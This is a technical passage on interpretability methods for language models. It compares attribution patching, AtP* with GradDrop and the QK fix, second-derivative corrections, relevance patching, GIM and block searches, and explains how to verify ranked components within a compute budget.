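GradDrop also fails when the opposing paths go through the same layers. If one head in layer 8 contributes +1.00 and another head in that layer contributes −0.99, dropping layer 8 removes both contributions, and dropping any other layer doesn't separate them.

### Evidence from Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues also used the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing to test GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B. They highlighted three large false negatives that GradDrop moved much closer to their true ranks.

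To find out whether cancellation had caused these errors, they computed each neuron's *direct effect ratio*, the size of its direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. The component in the worked example has a ratio of 10. The three neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 for components that can have a direct effect and 0 for all components, because most components are at earlier positions and can't have a direct effect.

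The ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well. If the total effect has the same sign as the direct effect, indirect effects cancel 81 percent of the direct effect in the first neuron and 92 percent in the second. Overstating the indirect effect by 23 percent would then reduce the estimated total effect to zero for the first neuron, and overstating it by 9 percent would do so for the second. Errors of that size are quite possible for a linear approximation to many later layers.

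The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain its error. Two indirect effects could still cancel. For example, if a component in the ten-layer model contributes +1.00 through layer 5 and −0.99 through layer 8, dropping layer 5 gives −0.99 and dropping layer 8 gives 1.00, which raises the score from 0.01 to 0.23. GradDrop would therefore correct for this kind of cancellation too, and its success on this neuron is some evidence that indirect effects cancelled there. The ratio is not evidence either way, because it is 0 for every component at an earlier position. Direct evidence that cancellation causes false negatives therefore comes from only two neurons. Kramár and colleagues do not report how many neurons with high ratios the ordinary estimate ranked correctly, so the risk of a false negative for a typical high-ratio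 neuron is unknown.

A researcher can test the explanation for a particular neuron with one more forward pass. The individual dropped estimates show which layer makes the largest difference. The researcher then patches the neuron again while holding that layer's output at its clean value. If the neuron's effect rises from 0.10 to about 1.00, the layer was cancelling most of that effect.

Across their other experiments, Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged. The remaining false negatives were a small minority of the important components. However, when they summarized the total compute needed to find the important components, AtP\* often looked worse than attribution patching with only the QK fix. Their summary weights finding the top ten components about as much as finding the next ninety, and the fixed compute GradDrop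 requires is large compared with that needed to verify ten components.

### What it costs

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass for each layer but no extra forward passes. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes, this adds the equivalent of 24 forward passes per prompt pair for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and 72 for Pythia-12B, which has 36. The program can keep a running sum of absolute values for each component instead of storing all the estimates. When it also applies the QK fix, it computes the changes in attention weights once and recomputes only the gradients on those weights.

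Reusing intermediate results reduces the extra computation to $(L+1)/2$ backward passes. Dropping layer 8, for example, does not change the gradients for later layers, so the program can reuse those from the ordinary backward pass and recompute only the rest. The extra computation is then equivalent to about 13 forward passes for GPT-2 Small and 37 for Pythia-12B.

For a search that verifies 1,000 components on one prompt pair in Pythia-12B, GradDrop adds 7 percent to the compute without reuse and less than 4 percent with it. That compute could instead verify 37 to 72 more components. Verifying more would be the better choice if the missed components were just below the cutoff, but cancellation can push a component's estimate so close to zero that it ranks much further down the list.

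### Many prompts and edges

GradDrop helps less when the search covers many prompt pairs. An estimate is far too low only when its error almost exactly matches the remaining effect, and a match on one pair usually doesn't recur on another. Suppose the component in the example has a true effect of 0.10 on each of four pairs, and its estimates are 0.01, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.12. They average 0.095, which is nearly right without GradDrop. With 120 pairs, a single estimate near zero lowers the average by less than 1 percent. Kramár and colleagues also found that averaging reduced GradDrop's benefit in their experiments. Averaging would not help if the gradient overstated the indirect effect by about 10 percent on every pair, because all the estimates would be too small.

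Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended method for edges because each receiving component would have up to $L$ different gradients, each needing a separate dot product. Removing duplicates reduces this to $(L+1)/2$ times the usual work, but GPT-2 Small would still need about 780 million multiplications instead of 120 million. For edges into single neurons, the program can avoid the extra work by combining the gradients first, but edges from neurons into queries and keys still take a lot of computation.

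The correction is also less necessary in a search over edges, because the search estimates many of the opposing effects separately. In the worked example, the component's edge to the output has an estimate of 1.00, and its edges into layer 8 have estimates that add up to −0.99. The component's total estimate is only 0.01, but its individual edges can rank high enough for the researcher to find it.

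## Flagging unreliable estimates and applying costlier corrections

The QK fix and GradDrop each target one known cause of error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang) instead uses second derivatives to estimate the largest part of the error, whatever its cause. A researcher can add the result to the attribution patching estimate to correct it, or treat the result as a warning that the estimate is unreliable.

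### The quadratic term and the remainder

Zhang and Wang split the error of attribution patching into two parts. For one prompt pair,

$$I(n) - \hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_n^{\top} H_n\, \delta_n + \Phi_n.$$

The quadratic term uses the second derivatives $H_n$ at the clean activation, and the remainder $\Phi_n$ contains everything else. If the second derivatives change by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most $L_3|\delta_n|^3/6$. Halving the length of a patch therefore cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

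Component 2 of the toy model contributes $a^2$ to the metric, and the patch shifts $a$ by −1.5. Attribution patching gives an estimated effect of −3, but the exact effect is −0.75. The second derivative of $a^2$ is 2, so the quadratic term is ½ × 2 × 1.5² = 2.25. Adding this term to the estimate gives the exact effect, −0.75, because the second derivative is constant and so the remainder is zero.

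A component with 768 entries has 768 × 768 second derivatives, but the formula only uses the product $H_n\delta_n$. The program runs the usual backward pass, keeps a record of how it computed the gradient, and takes the dot product of the gradient and $\delta_n$, which is a single number. A second backward pass from that number gives $H_n\delta_n$, called a *Hessian-vector product*. For component 2, the gradient is $2a$, and multiplying it by −1.5 gives $-3a$, whose derivative, −3, is the Hessian-vector product. Multiplying −3 by −1.5 gives 4.5, and half of that is the quadratic term, 2.25.

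### Splitting the patch into steps

The correction can make an estimate worse if the second derivative changes a lot along the patch. Suppose the metric is $a^3$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to −1, so the exact effect is −2. The slope at 1 is 3, which gives an estimate of −6 and an error of 4. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the quadratic term is ½ × 6 × 2² = 12. The corrected estimate is +6, which has the wrong sign and an error of 8.

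The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps. It recomputes the slope and the second derivative at the start of each step, then adds up the corrected estimates for all the steps. Each step is $K$ times shorter, so its remainder is $K^3$ times smaller. With $K$ steps, the limit on the total remainder falls as $1/K^2$:

| Steps | Corrected estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.00 | 8.00 |
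| 2 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | −1.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 | −1.92 | 0.08 |

Nobody knows $L_3$ for a real model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the second derivatives at three points along each patch. The resulting limit held for 95 percent of head-prompt combinations in Gemma-2-2B, but only 82 percent in GPT-2 Small, where most failures were in the first layer. The limit is therefore a rough guide to the size of the remainder and can't rule out a large one.

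### Errors before and after correction

The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
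| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Pythia-410M behaves like the cubic example at first. A single step more than doubles the error, and five steps bring it below its starting value. These two results fit a decline towards about 17 percent. If the whole error fell as $1/K^2$, five steps would reduce the one-step error of 47.5 percent to 1.9 percent. Zhang and Wang also found diminishing returns beyond ten steps.

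The correction works better on typical components. One step reduced the median error for heads from 4.1 to 1.1 percent in Pythia-410M and from 7.4 to 0.8 percent in Gemma-2-2B. For the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, it reduced the median error from 42 to 14 percent.

The correction changes the sizes of the estimates much more than their ranking, and a search uses only the ranking. One of the clearest improvements is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which the screen ranked 27th although its exact effect was the seventh largest. The correction raises its estimate from 0.17 to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. The new estimate is still only about half the exact effect of 0.77, but a search that verifies the top 12 heads would now find it. Over all 144 heads, however, Kendall's τ between the estimated and exact rankings went from 0.568 to 0.567. Most of the corrections changed the sizes of the estimates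 without improving their order.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, using five steps raised the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 70 to 83 percent. The overlap for the top 20 heads rose only from 49 to 54 percent.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also divide the quadratic term by the estimate to get a *reliability score*:

$$\tilde{R}(n) = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_n^{\top} H_n\, \delta_n\right|}{|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n)|}.$$

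Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. Component 2 has a score of 2.25/3 = 0.75, and its error is also 75 percent of its estimate. In the cubic example, the score is 12/6 = 2, but the error is only 67 percent of the estimate because the remainder offsets much of the quadratic term.

The score was tested on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, with an estimate counted as bad if its relative error was above 50 percent. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components. It caught 89 percent of the bad estimates (the recall), and 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). At these rates, the score would flag 400 out of 1,000 components, of which 144 would have bad estimates, and would miss about 18 bad estimates among the other 600. Unflagged estimates are therefore fairly safe, though most flagged estimates are also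 good.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. When the components were split into quarters by patch size, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest patches. The two forward passes give the size of each patch, so a researcher can treat scores for very small patches with more caution.

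The share of flagged components is uncertain. One reported figure is 40 percent, but an appendix gives 7 percent for the same model and threshold and does not explain the difference. Anyone planning to measure every flagged component should count them first.

The score can also be low when the estimate is bad. For example, when a patch lowers the log-odds of an attention weight from 0 to −8, the linear estimate is four times too large, but the score is zero because the sigmoid's second derivative at 0 is zero. Conversely, a negligible component can have a high score because its estimate is close to zero. If the estimate is 0.001 and the quadratic term is 0.002, the score is 2. To find false negatives, it makes more sense to sort components by the absolute value of the corrected estimate than by the score.

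### The cost of scoring every component

Zhang and Wang propose *Screen–Flag–Fix*, a procedure that estimates every effect, flags the components with high scores, and corrects only those. They report that on GPT-2 Small, with a threshold of 0.1, it achieves 97 percent of the improvement from correcting everything and uses 28 percent of the compute.

The score's numerator is the correction itself. Once a program has scored every component, correcting all of them takes one addition each, so flagging saves nothing if the fix is the one-step correction. In the paper's timings for edges in GPT-2 Small, the screen takes 1.6 seconds and correcting every edge takes 5.8 seconds. The paper estimates 1.9 seconds for correcting only the flagged 7 percent, which is the screen plus 7 percent of the extra 4.2 seconds. This estimate leaves out the time needed to score the other 93 percent.

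An appendix describes a way to score everything with one shared Hessian-vector product. The whole calculation took 1.1 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 Small, where the screen alone took 0.4, and 8.9 seconds for Pythia-2.8B, where the screen took 3.1. It therefore takes 2.8 or 2.9 times as long as the screen, which is equivalent to about 11 forward passes per prompt pair, or seven more than the screen.

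But the shared calculation mixes the effects of different components. In the earlier example of a component that needs both $A$ and $B$, with output $AB$, attribution patching correctly estimates that noising $A$ has an effect of −1. The shared product also shifts $B$, which changes the slope for $A$ and adds a correction of +0.5, so the estimate becomes −0.5 instead of the correct −1.

Calculating a separate score for each component avoids this, but needs at least one extra backward pass per component. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as measuring the component's exact effect by activation patching, so separate scores don't save compute.

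It is unclear which version produced the main results. The score's definition requires separate calculations, and the running times for the largest models also suggest that these were used. The slowest task took 28.7 GPU-hours for at most 200 prompts, or more than 500 seconds per prompt. The shared calculation took only 8.9 seconds in Pythia-2.8B, which is about a third the size of the largest models.

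In a two-stage search, the shared correction is best used as an alternative way to rank components. A researcher can compute it with about seven extra forward passes and use the pilot to check whether it predicts exact effects better than the original screen. Even if it does, activation patching should still provide the final measurements, because it takes less compute than a separate correction and has no approximation error.

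### Are local fixes incomplete?

Zhang and Wang call earlier fixes, including AtP\*, "structurally incomplete" because most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. For neurons taken before their activation function, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than the activation function's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function's second derivative alone left an error of more than 750 percent.

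This is good evidence against using local second derivatives to correct these neurons. However, neither the QK fix nor GradDrop uses second derivatives, and AtP\* works with neuron values taken after the activation function.

The saturated attention weight from earlier shows why this matters. A patch lowers its log-odds from 6 to −2:

| Method | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.020 |
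| One-step correction | −0.098 |
| Five-step correction | −0.920 |
| QK fix | −0.878 (exact) |

The second derivative is also small where the sigmoid is flat, so one correction step recovers only 11 percent of the change. The score of about 4 would at least flag this estimate as unreliable. The QK fix computes the change in the attention weight exactly but still approximates everything after the softmax.

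The paper's main results table leaves out AtP\*, but an appendix includes it in a comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. For heads, the error was 4.4 percent with uncorrected attribution patching, 2.9 percent with AtP\* and 1.0 percent with the one-step correction. For neurons before the activation function, the errors were 35.2, 33.8 and 11.7 percent, respectively.

These figures probably do not measure AtP\* as Kramár and colleagues defined it. Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation, and they describe the QK fix as linearizing the softmax, although the fix was designed to avoid that approximation. They also list AtP\* as needing only as much compute as attribution patching, but GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each of the model's 24 layers. They tested head outputs, and the QK fix does not change the estimates for those.

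The newer paper does not contradict the evidence from Pythia-12B that the QK fix reduces false negatives among queries and keys. A fix can recover important components that the search would otherwise miss, even if it leaves most of the average error. There is a sound case that local fixes are incomplete, but it does not justify dropping the QK fix from a search over queries and keys.

### Integrated gradients

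*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the clean activation with the average slope along the patch:

$$I(n) = \int_0^1 \delta_n^{\top}\, \nabla f_n\big(n(x^{\text{clean}}) + t\,\delta_n\big)\, dt.$$

Multiplying the average slope by the shift gives the exact effect if the program evaluates the slope at enough points. In the cubic example, the slope $3a^2$ averages 1 between −1 and 1, and the shift is −2, so the exact effect is −2. Ten evenly spaced points give −1.98.

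Applying integrated gradients to each component separately takes a forward and a backward pass for every interpolation point, and each component needs its own set of points. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching measures the same heads' effects exactly with only 1,024 forward passes. Integrated gradients for separate components is therefore useful for studying approximation errors, but makes no sense as a step in the search.

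Part of the error measured in the paper may come from a difference in how the experiment computed the exact and estimated effects, though the paper does not investigate this. If curvature caused the errors, using more points in integrated gradients should bring them close to zero. But on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3 percent with ten points and 18.5 percent with 35. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 40.6 percent, almost the same as the 40.7 percent for the five-step correction, so the two methods agree with each other but not with activation patching.

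A much faster version moves all the components from clean to noise together, so the number of passes depends only on the number of points. However, it doesn't measure the effect of noising each component alone. If either $A$ or $B$ is enough to produce a behaviour, noising $A$ alone has no effect. When both move from 1 to 0 together, the slope for $A$, which is $1 - B$, rises from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.5. This estimate correctly shows that $A$ contributes to the mechanism, but $A$ will be discarded because verification will measure an effect of zero.

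### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching and GIM avoid these repeated passes by changing how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. Both take the same three passes as attribution patching.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari et al.) introduces relevance patching, which replaces some of the slopes with fixed multipliers. GELU, for example, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The ordinary gradient accounts for changes in this factor, but relevance patching treats it as constant. At an input of −0.75, the slope of GELU is almost zero and the factor is 0.227. If a patch raises the input to 1.25, the output rises by 1.29. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.002 and relevance patching predicts 0.45, which is still too low but no longer negligible. Relevance patching also treats the denominator in layer normalization as constant.

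Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the correlation between estimated and exact effects on 100 indirect object prompts. In each pair below, the first figure is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention layer outputs | MLP layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
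| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The improvement is large for MLP layers in the GPT-2 models, but agreement in Qwen2-7B remains modest. The components tested were all whole layers or the whole residual stream, which a researcher can often patch exactly. The experiment did not test single heads or neurons, for which frozen normalization may do more harm than good. It also used the ordinary gradient for the attention softmax, so saturated attention would still cause false negatives.

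GIM, the method by Edin and colleagues that spreads out attention during the backward pass, also freezes layer normalization and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. Their example is a query of $4x$ and a key of $5x$, whose product is $20x^2$. Moving $x$ from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate is a drop of 360, because the query and the key each contribute 180, and halving the gradient corrects the estimate to 180.

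Halving is exact here only because the patch sets $x$ to zero. If $x$ goes from 3 to 2 instead, the product falls by 100. The gradient predicts a fall of 120, which is fairly close, but halving it gives 60. Edin and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that one component may affect the query much more than the key. GIM is meant to predict joint changes, for which these single-component inaccuracies may matter less.

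### Accurate components and faithful circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), tests a circuit by keeping it intact and patching everything outside it with noise activations. Its *faithfulness* is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. In the running example, the full model has a logit difference of about 3.5 and the fully patched model about −3.5. A circuit with a difference of 1.4 therefore has a faithfulness of 4.9/7 = 0.7.

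The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, where higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it also penalizes circuits that outperform the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task.

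The table shows errors on single heads in GPT-2 Small alongside CPR for circuits of edges, all on indirect object identification. The head errors and the five-step results come from Zhang and Wang, and the other CPR scores come from Edin and colleagues. For integrated gradients, the head error is for the version that moves each component separately, while the CPR scores are for the version that moves all components together.

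| Method | Error on top five heads | CPR, GPT-2 Small | CPR, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0% | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching | 18.1% | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Five-step correction | 3.0% | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3% | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| GIM | 54.7% | 2.24 | 2.02 |

GIM has by far the largest error on single heads but produces some of the best circuits. Across all 11 combinations of model and task, its average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. Its advantage disappears under CMD, where GIM and integrated gradients both averaged 0.07 and attribution patching averaged 0.08. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it penalizes a method for correctly finding components with negative effects.

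Exact patching found the best circuits in GPT-2 Small but did worse than three approximations in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It did even worse in a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where its AUC for telling the circuit's edges from the others was 0.28, worse than guessing. Attribution patching had an AUC of 0.73. *MIB* gives two possible reasons. Exact patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and measuring each edge separately may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because attribution patching also treats edges separately, and a method that considers many edges at once when learning which to keep was not the best either.

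A good benchmark score for circuits is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a search that verifies components one at a time. GIM is a poor first choice for that search, and the pilot should compare each candidate screen's estimates with the exact effects of patching single components. GIM and the joint version of integrated gradients are more useful for assembling a circuit, because they can find components that have little effect alone but matter in combination.

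## Verifying the ranked components within a budget

After the screen has ranked the components, most of the remaining compute goes to exact measurements, which take one forward pass per component and prompt pair. The program has already stored the noise activations and the clean metric, so verification is a simple loop:

1. Take the unmeasured component with the largest estimate.
2. Run the clean prompt with that component's noise activation and record the change in the metric. With several prompt pairs, do this for each pair and average the signed changes.
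3. Insert the component into a second list, sorted by the absolute size of its measured effect.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, or when a long run of measured effects has stayed below the importance threshold. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The second list is the result of the search. The estimates decide only which components get onto it.

A program can run many copies of the prompt together, with a different component patched in each. Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 attention-head effects in Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds, using batches of 16. Patching a component doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, so a program that keeps the clean activations can start each run at the component's own layer. This roughly halves the compute if the components are spread evenly over the layers.

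### Why a run of small effects guarantees nothing

Suppose the search stops once 100 components in a row have effects below the threshold. Important components may still remain, for two reasons.

First, the search can stop too early by chance. Suppose that 1 percent of the remaining components are important and the screen no longer separates them from the others. Any 100 components in a row then have a 37 percent chance of containing no important one. The search checks for such a run after every measurement, so on average it will stop after about 170 measurements. With 550,000 neurons left, it would leave about 5,500 important ones unmeasured.

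The second problem is that false negatives are unevenly spread through the ranking. Saturation and cancellation push estimates towards zero, so missed components can be near the bottom of the list, and a run of small effects at rank 300 is no evidence about rank 300,000. Even a mild error can make a stopping rule end the search too early. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the GPT-2 Small head with the seventh-largest exact effect ranked 27th in the screen, and a researcher would have had no reason to continue based on the first 26 measurements.

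A stopping rule is still sensible because it avoids wasting runs on negligible components. The saved runs can be used for subset sampling, which provides evidence about all the unverified components by patching random sets of them. Researchers should fix the stopping rule in advance and report it with the number of components verified.

### Measuring the final effects on new prompts

Activation patching gives the exact effect on a single prompt pair. When the prompts are a sample from a larger set, the average effect over them has sampling error, so picking the components with the largest averages tends to select those whose effects the sample overestimates.

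For example, suppose 200 verified components all have a true average effect of 0.2 logits, and each component's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 prompts, the standard error is 0.11. About 18 components will have a measured average above the threshold of 0.35 logits, and the largest will be around 0.5. On 20 new prompts, the same 18 components will average about 0.2, and only one or two of them will exceed the threshold again.

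The researcher should therefore choose the components on one set of prompts and report effects from another. In this example, the second measurement takes 360 patched runs and 40 ordinary runs to get the activations. The two sets must not contain near-copies of each other. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether errors learned on some prompts carry over to others, they kept each contrast and its reversal on the same side of the split. Some of their indirect object prompts also used different names and sentence templates, which is a harder test than recombining the same names.

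New prompts are unnecessary when the search covers every prompt of interest. The 120 indirect object pairs of Kramár and colleagues include every ordered choice of three names from a list of six, so an average over all of them has no sampling error. A claim about other names would need new prompts.

### The cost of verified recall

To compare searches, Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes needed to verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects. This is the *cost of verified recall*. If the estimates take $E$ passes and $r_j$ is the screen's rank for the component with the $j$th largest effect, then for one prompt pair

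$$C(K) = E + \max_{j \leq K} r_j.$$

An oracle that already knew the correct order would need $K$ passes to verify the top $K$ components. Using the ranking to find the seven most important heads in GPT-2 Small takes at least 4 + 27 = 31 passes per prompt, because one of them is ranked 27th. The oracle would need 7, and patching every head takes 144.

Because the formula takes a maximum, one badly ranked component determines the number of passes needed for the whole set. Suppose a screen puts 99 of the top 100 neurons in its first 300 places and the last one at 40,000. Finding all 100 takes 40,004 passes, but finding 90 of them takes at most 304. Kramár and colleagues therefore report the number of passes needed for 90 percent recall as well as for 100 percent. A large gap between the two means that a few badly ranked components account for most of the passes.

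They also summarize each curve with one number, the inverse-rank-weighted geometric mean cost relative to the oracle:

$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K} \ln \frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right).$$

The weight $1/K$ gives the ranges of $K$ 1–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 similar influence on the average, and averaging logarithms keeps the largest costs from dominating it. A perfect search has a relative cost of 1.

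This summary penalizes methods that need many passes before verification begins. Suppose three screens of Pythia-12B all ranked the top 1,000 components perfectly. Their relative costs would be 1.6 for attribution patching (4 passes), 1.8 for attribution patching with the QK fix (about 6 passes), and 6.2 for AtP\* (about 78 passes). But finding all 1,000 components would take 1,004 passes with ordinary attribution patching and 1,078 with AtP\*, a difference of 7 percent. For a search that verifies hundreds of components, the number of passes needed at the intended $K$ is more informative than the summary.

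### The comparison on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues ran the comparison on four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They used three single prompt pairs and two sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Clean prompt | Noise prompt | Pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Names Barcelona and asks for the country | Names Beijing instead | 1 | Neurons |
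| Indirect object | When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to | The same, but Ashley gives the drink | 1 | Attention |
| Random text | Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously | also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when | 1 | Both, separately |
| Indirect object set | Two names, one of them repeated | A third name replaces the repetition | 120 | Attention |
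| "A" or "an" set | Two example sentences, then an object that takes "a" | The same, with an object that takes "an" | 100 | Neurons |

The random pair tests whether the method depends on carefully designed prompts. Its texts come from a public collection, and the only requirement was that the smallest model could predict the final word of each.

The paper plots the compute each method needed but gives no table of values, so the comparison is best read as a ranking of the methods. On the single indirect object pair, ordinary attribution patching found most of the important attention components with less compute than the searches that don't use gradients. The two corrections made the most difference at the 100 percent target, where a few badly ranked components determine how much compute the search needs. The search can skip those few at the 90 percent target, and the curves for Pythia-12B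 show that AtP\* ranked only a small minority of important components far down the list.

For neurons, any difference between AtP\* and ordinary attribution patching comes from GradDrop. Attribution patching also worked well on the random pair, and it was still the best basis for a search on the two sets of prompts, especially with the QK fix for attention.

Zhang and colleagues provide more recent evidence from a different model, Gemma-2-9B. They verified the neurons with the largest estimates in one layer of 14,336 neurons at a time, using about as much computing time as 256 exact measurements plus a small overhead. On all three tasks, the search found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects on each prompt.

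Finding the largest effects is much easier than getting every effect right. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many verifications it took to bring the total error over all neurons in a layer down to a given share of the total effect:

| Task | Checks for 1% error | Checks for 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2,416 | 8,128 |
| Factual completion | 5,664 | 9,904 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 32 | 5,472 |

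Reaching 0.5 percent required patching between 38 and 69 percent of the layer. A small verification budget is therefore enough to reliably identify the top few neurons in these layers, but not to map all of them accurately.

When the same paper ranked Gemma's neurons with AtP\* and then patched the top 256, the average error on indirect object identification was 1.286 percent, compared with 1.292 percent for ordinary attribution patching followed by verification. The results for the other two tasks were just as close. Ranking with AtP\* added between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds per layer, enough time for roughly 100 to 380 more exact measurements at the speed of the exhaustive run. But an average over 14,336 neurons would hardly change if GradDrop recovered two or three large false negatives, so this result doesn't rule out the benefit that Kramár and colleagues saw in Pythia-12B.

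### Searches that need no gradient

The simplest alternative is to patch components in random order. If there are $N$ components, finding all of the top $K$ takes $(N+1)K/(K+1)$ runs on average. With 8,640 components, finding the top ten takes about 7,855 runs, so a researcher might as well patch every component.

With many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues improve on this by alternating between two phases. In the first, they patch every unverified component on one untried pair. In the second, they rank the components by the average size of the effects seen so far and verify the top few on all the pairs. For 8,640 components and 120 pairs, the first phase takes 8,640 runs, and verifying the top 72 takes about 8,640 more. This fairly quickly finds components that matter on most prompts, but a component that matters on only one pair in 120 would take about 60 rounds to show any effect.

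*Block search* assigns components to blocks at random, patches each block once as a group, and then tests the members of the blocks one at a time, starting with the block that had the largest effect. With $N$ components in blocks of size $B$, and $m$ important components in separate blocks, this takes about $N/B + mB$ runs, which is smallest when $B = \sqrt{N/m}$. For 50 important components among 552,960 neurons, the best block size is about 105, and the search takes about 10,500 runs.

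*Hierarchical search* avoids choosing a single block size by grouping small blocks into larger ones. It measures the largest blocks, splits the one with the biggest effect, and measures the parts. It then continues with the most promising remaining block until it reaches single components. If only one component had any effect and each block split into $b$ parts, finding it would take about $b \log_b N$ runs. This number is lowest when $b$ is $e$, about 2.7, so Kramár and colleagues split each block into three. Finding one important neuron among 552,960 would then take about 36 runs.

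These estimates assume that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects, and that the important member stands out. Both assumptions are unsafe for large blocks. If a block contains one neuron with an effect of +1 and another with −1, the total is zero and the search may never examine its members. In a hierarchical search, the first split would patch about 184,000 neurons together, so thousands of small effects and interactions could hide the important one. This helps explain why attribution patching did better on the Pythia models, even though block searches need so little compute in the ideal case.

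Block searches are most useful when the gradient is uninformative, as with metrics that change in jumps, such as accuracy, or when a backward pass would need too much memory. They also suit whole layers at many positions. For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues favour fixed blocks because the results are easy to interpret. The hierarchical version is a better choice when very few components matter and the rest have almost no effect. Both versions have to repeat their measurements for every prompt pair, whereas each run of subset sampling can use a different pair.

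The blocks can also follow the structure of the model. Nanda suggests patching whole heads first and splitting only the important ones by position. On a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, patching all 1,200 heads and then splitting the top 50 would take 1,200 + 5,000 = 6,200 runs, instead of the 120,000 needed to patch every head at every position. This search would miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel, but the blocks are meaningful parts of the model, and a researcher can often guess which ones to split.

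### Which version of attribution patching to use

Kramár and colleagues recommend a different version for each of these cases:

| Components | One prompt pair | A set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| Neurons after the activation function | AtP\* | Attribution patching |

The only difference between the two columns is GradDrop, which matters less when the search averages over many prompts.

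How much work to do after the screen depends on which errors matter. A researcher who needs to be confident that no component with a large effect was missed should verify the top components and then use subset sampling on the rest. If missing a few components would do no harm, the subset runs are unnecessary. If false positives would do no harm either, Kramár and colleagues accept skipping verification altogether. Skipping it could be reasonable for generating ideas, but not for claiming which component matters most, since the toy model's top-ranked component had only the third-largest effect.

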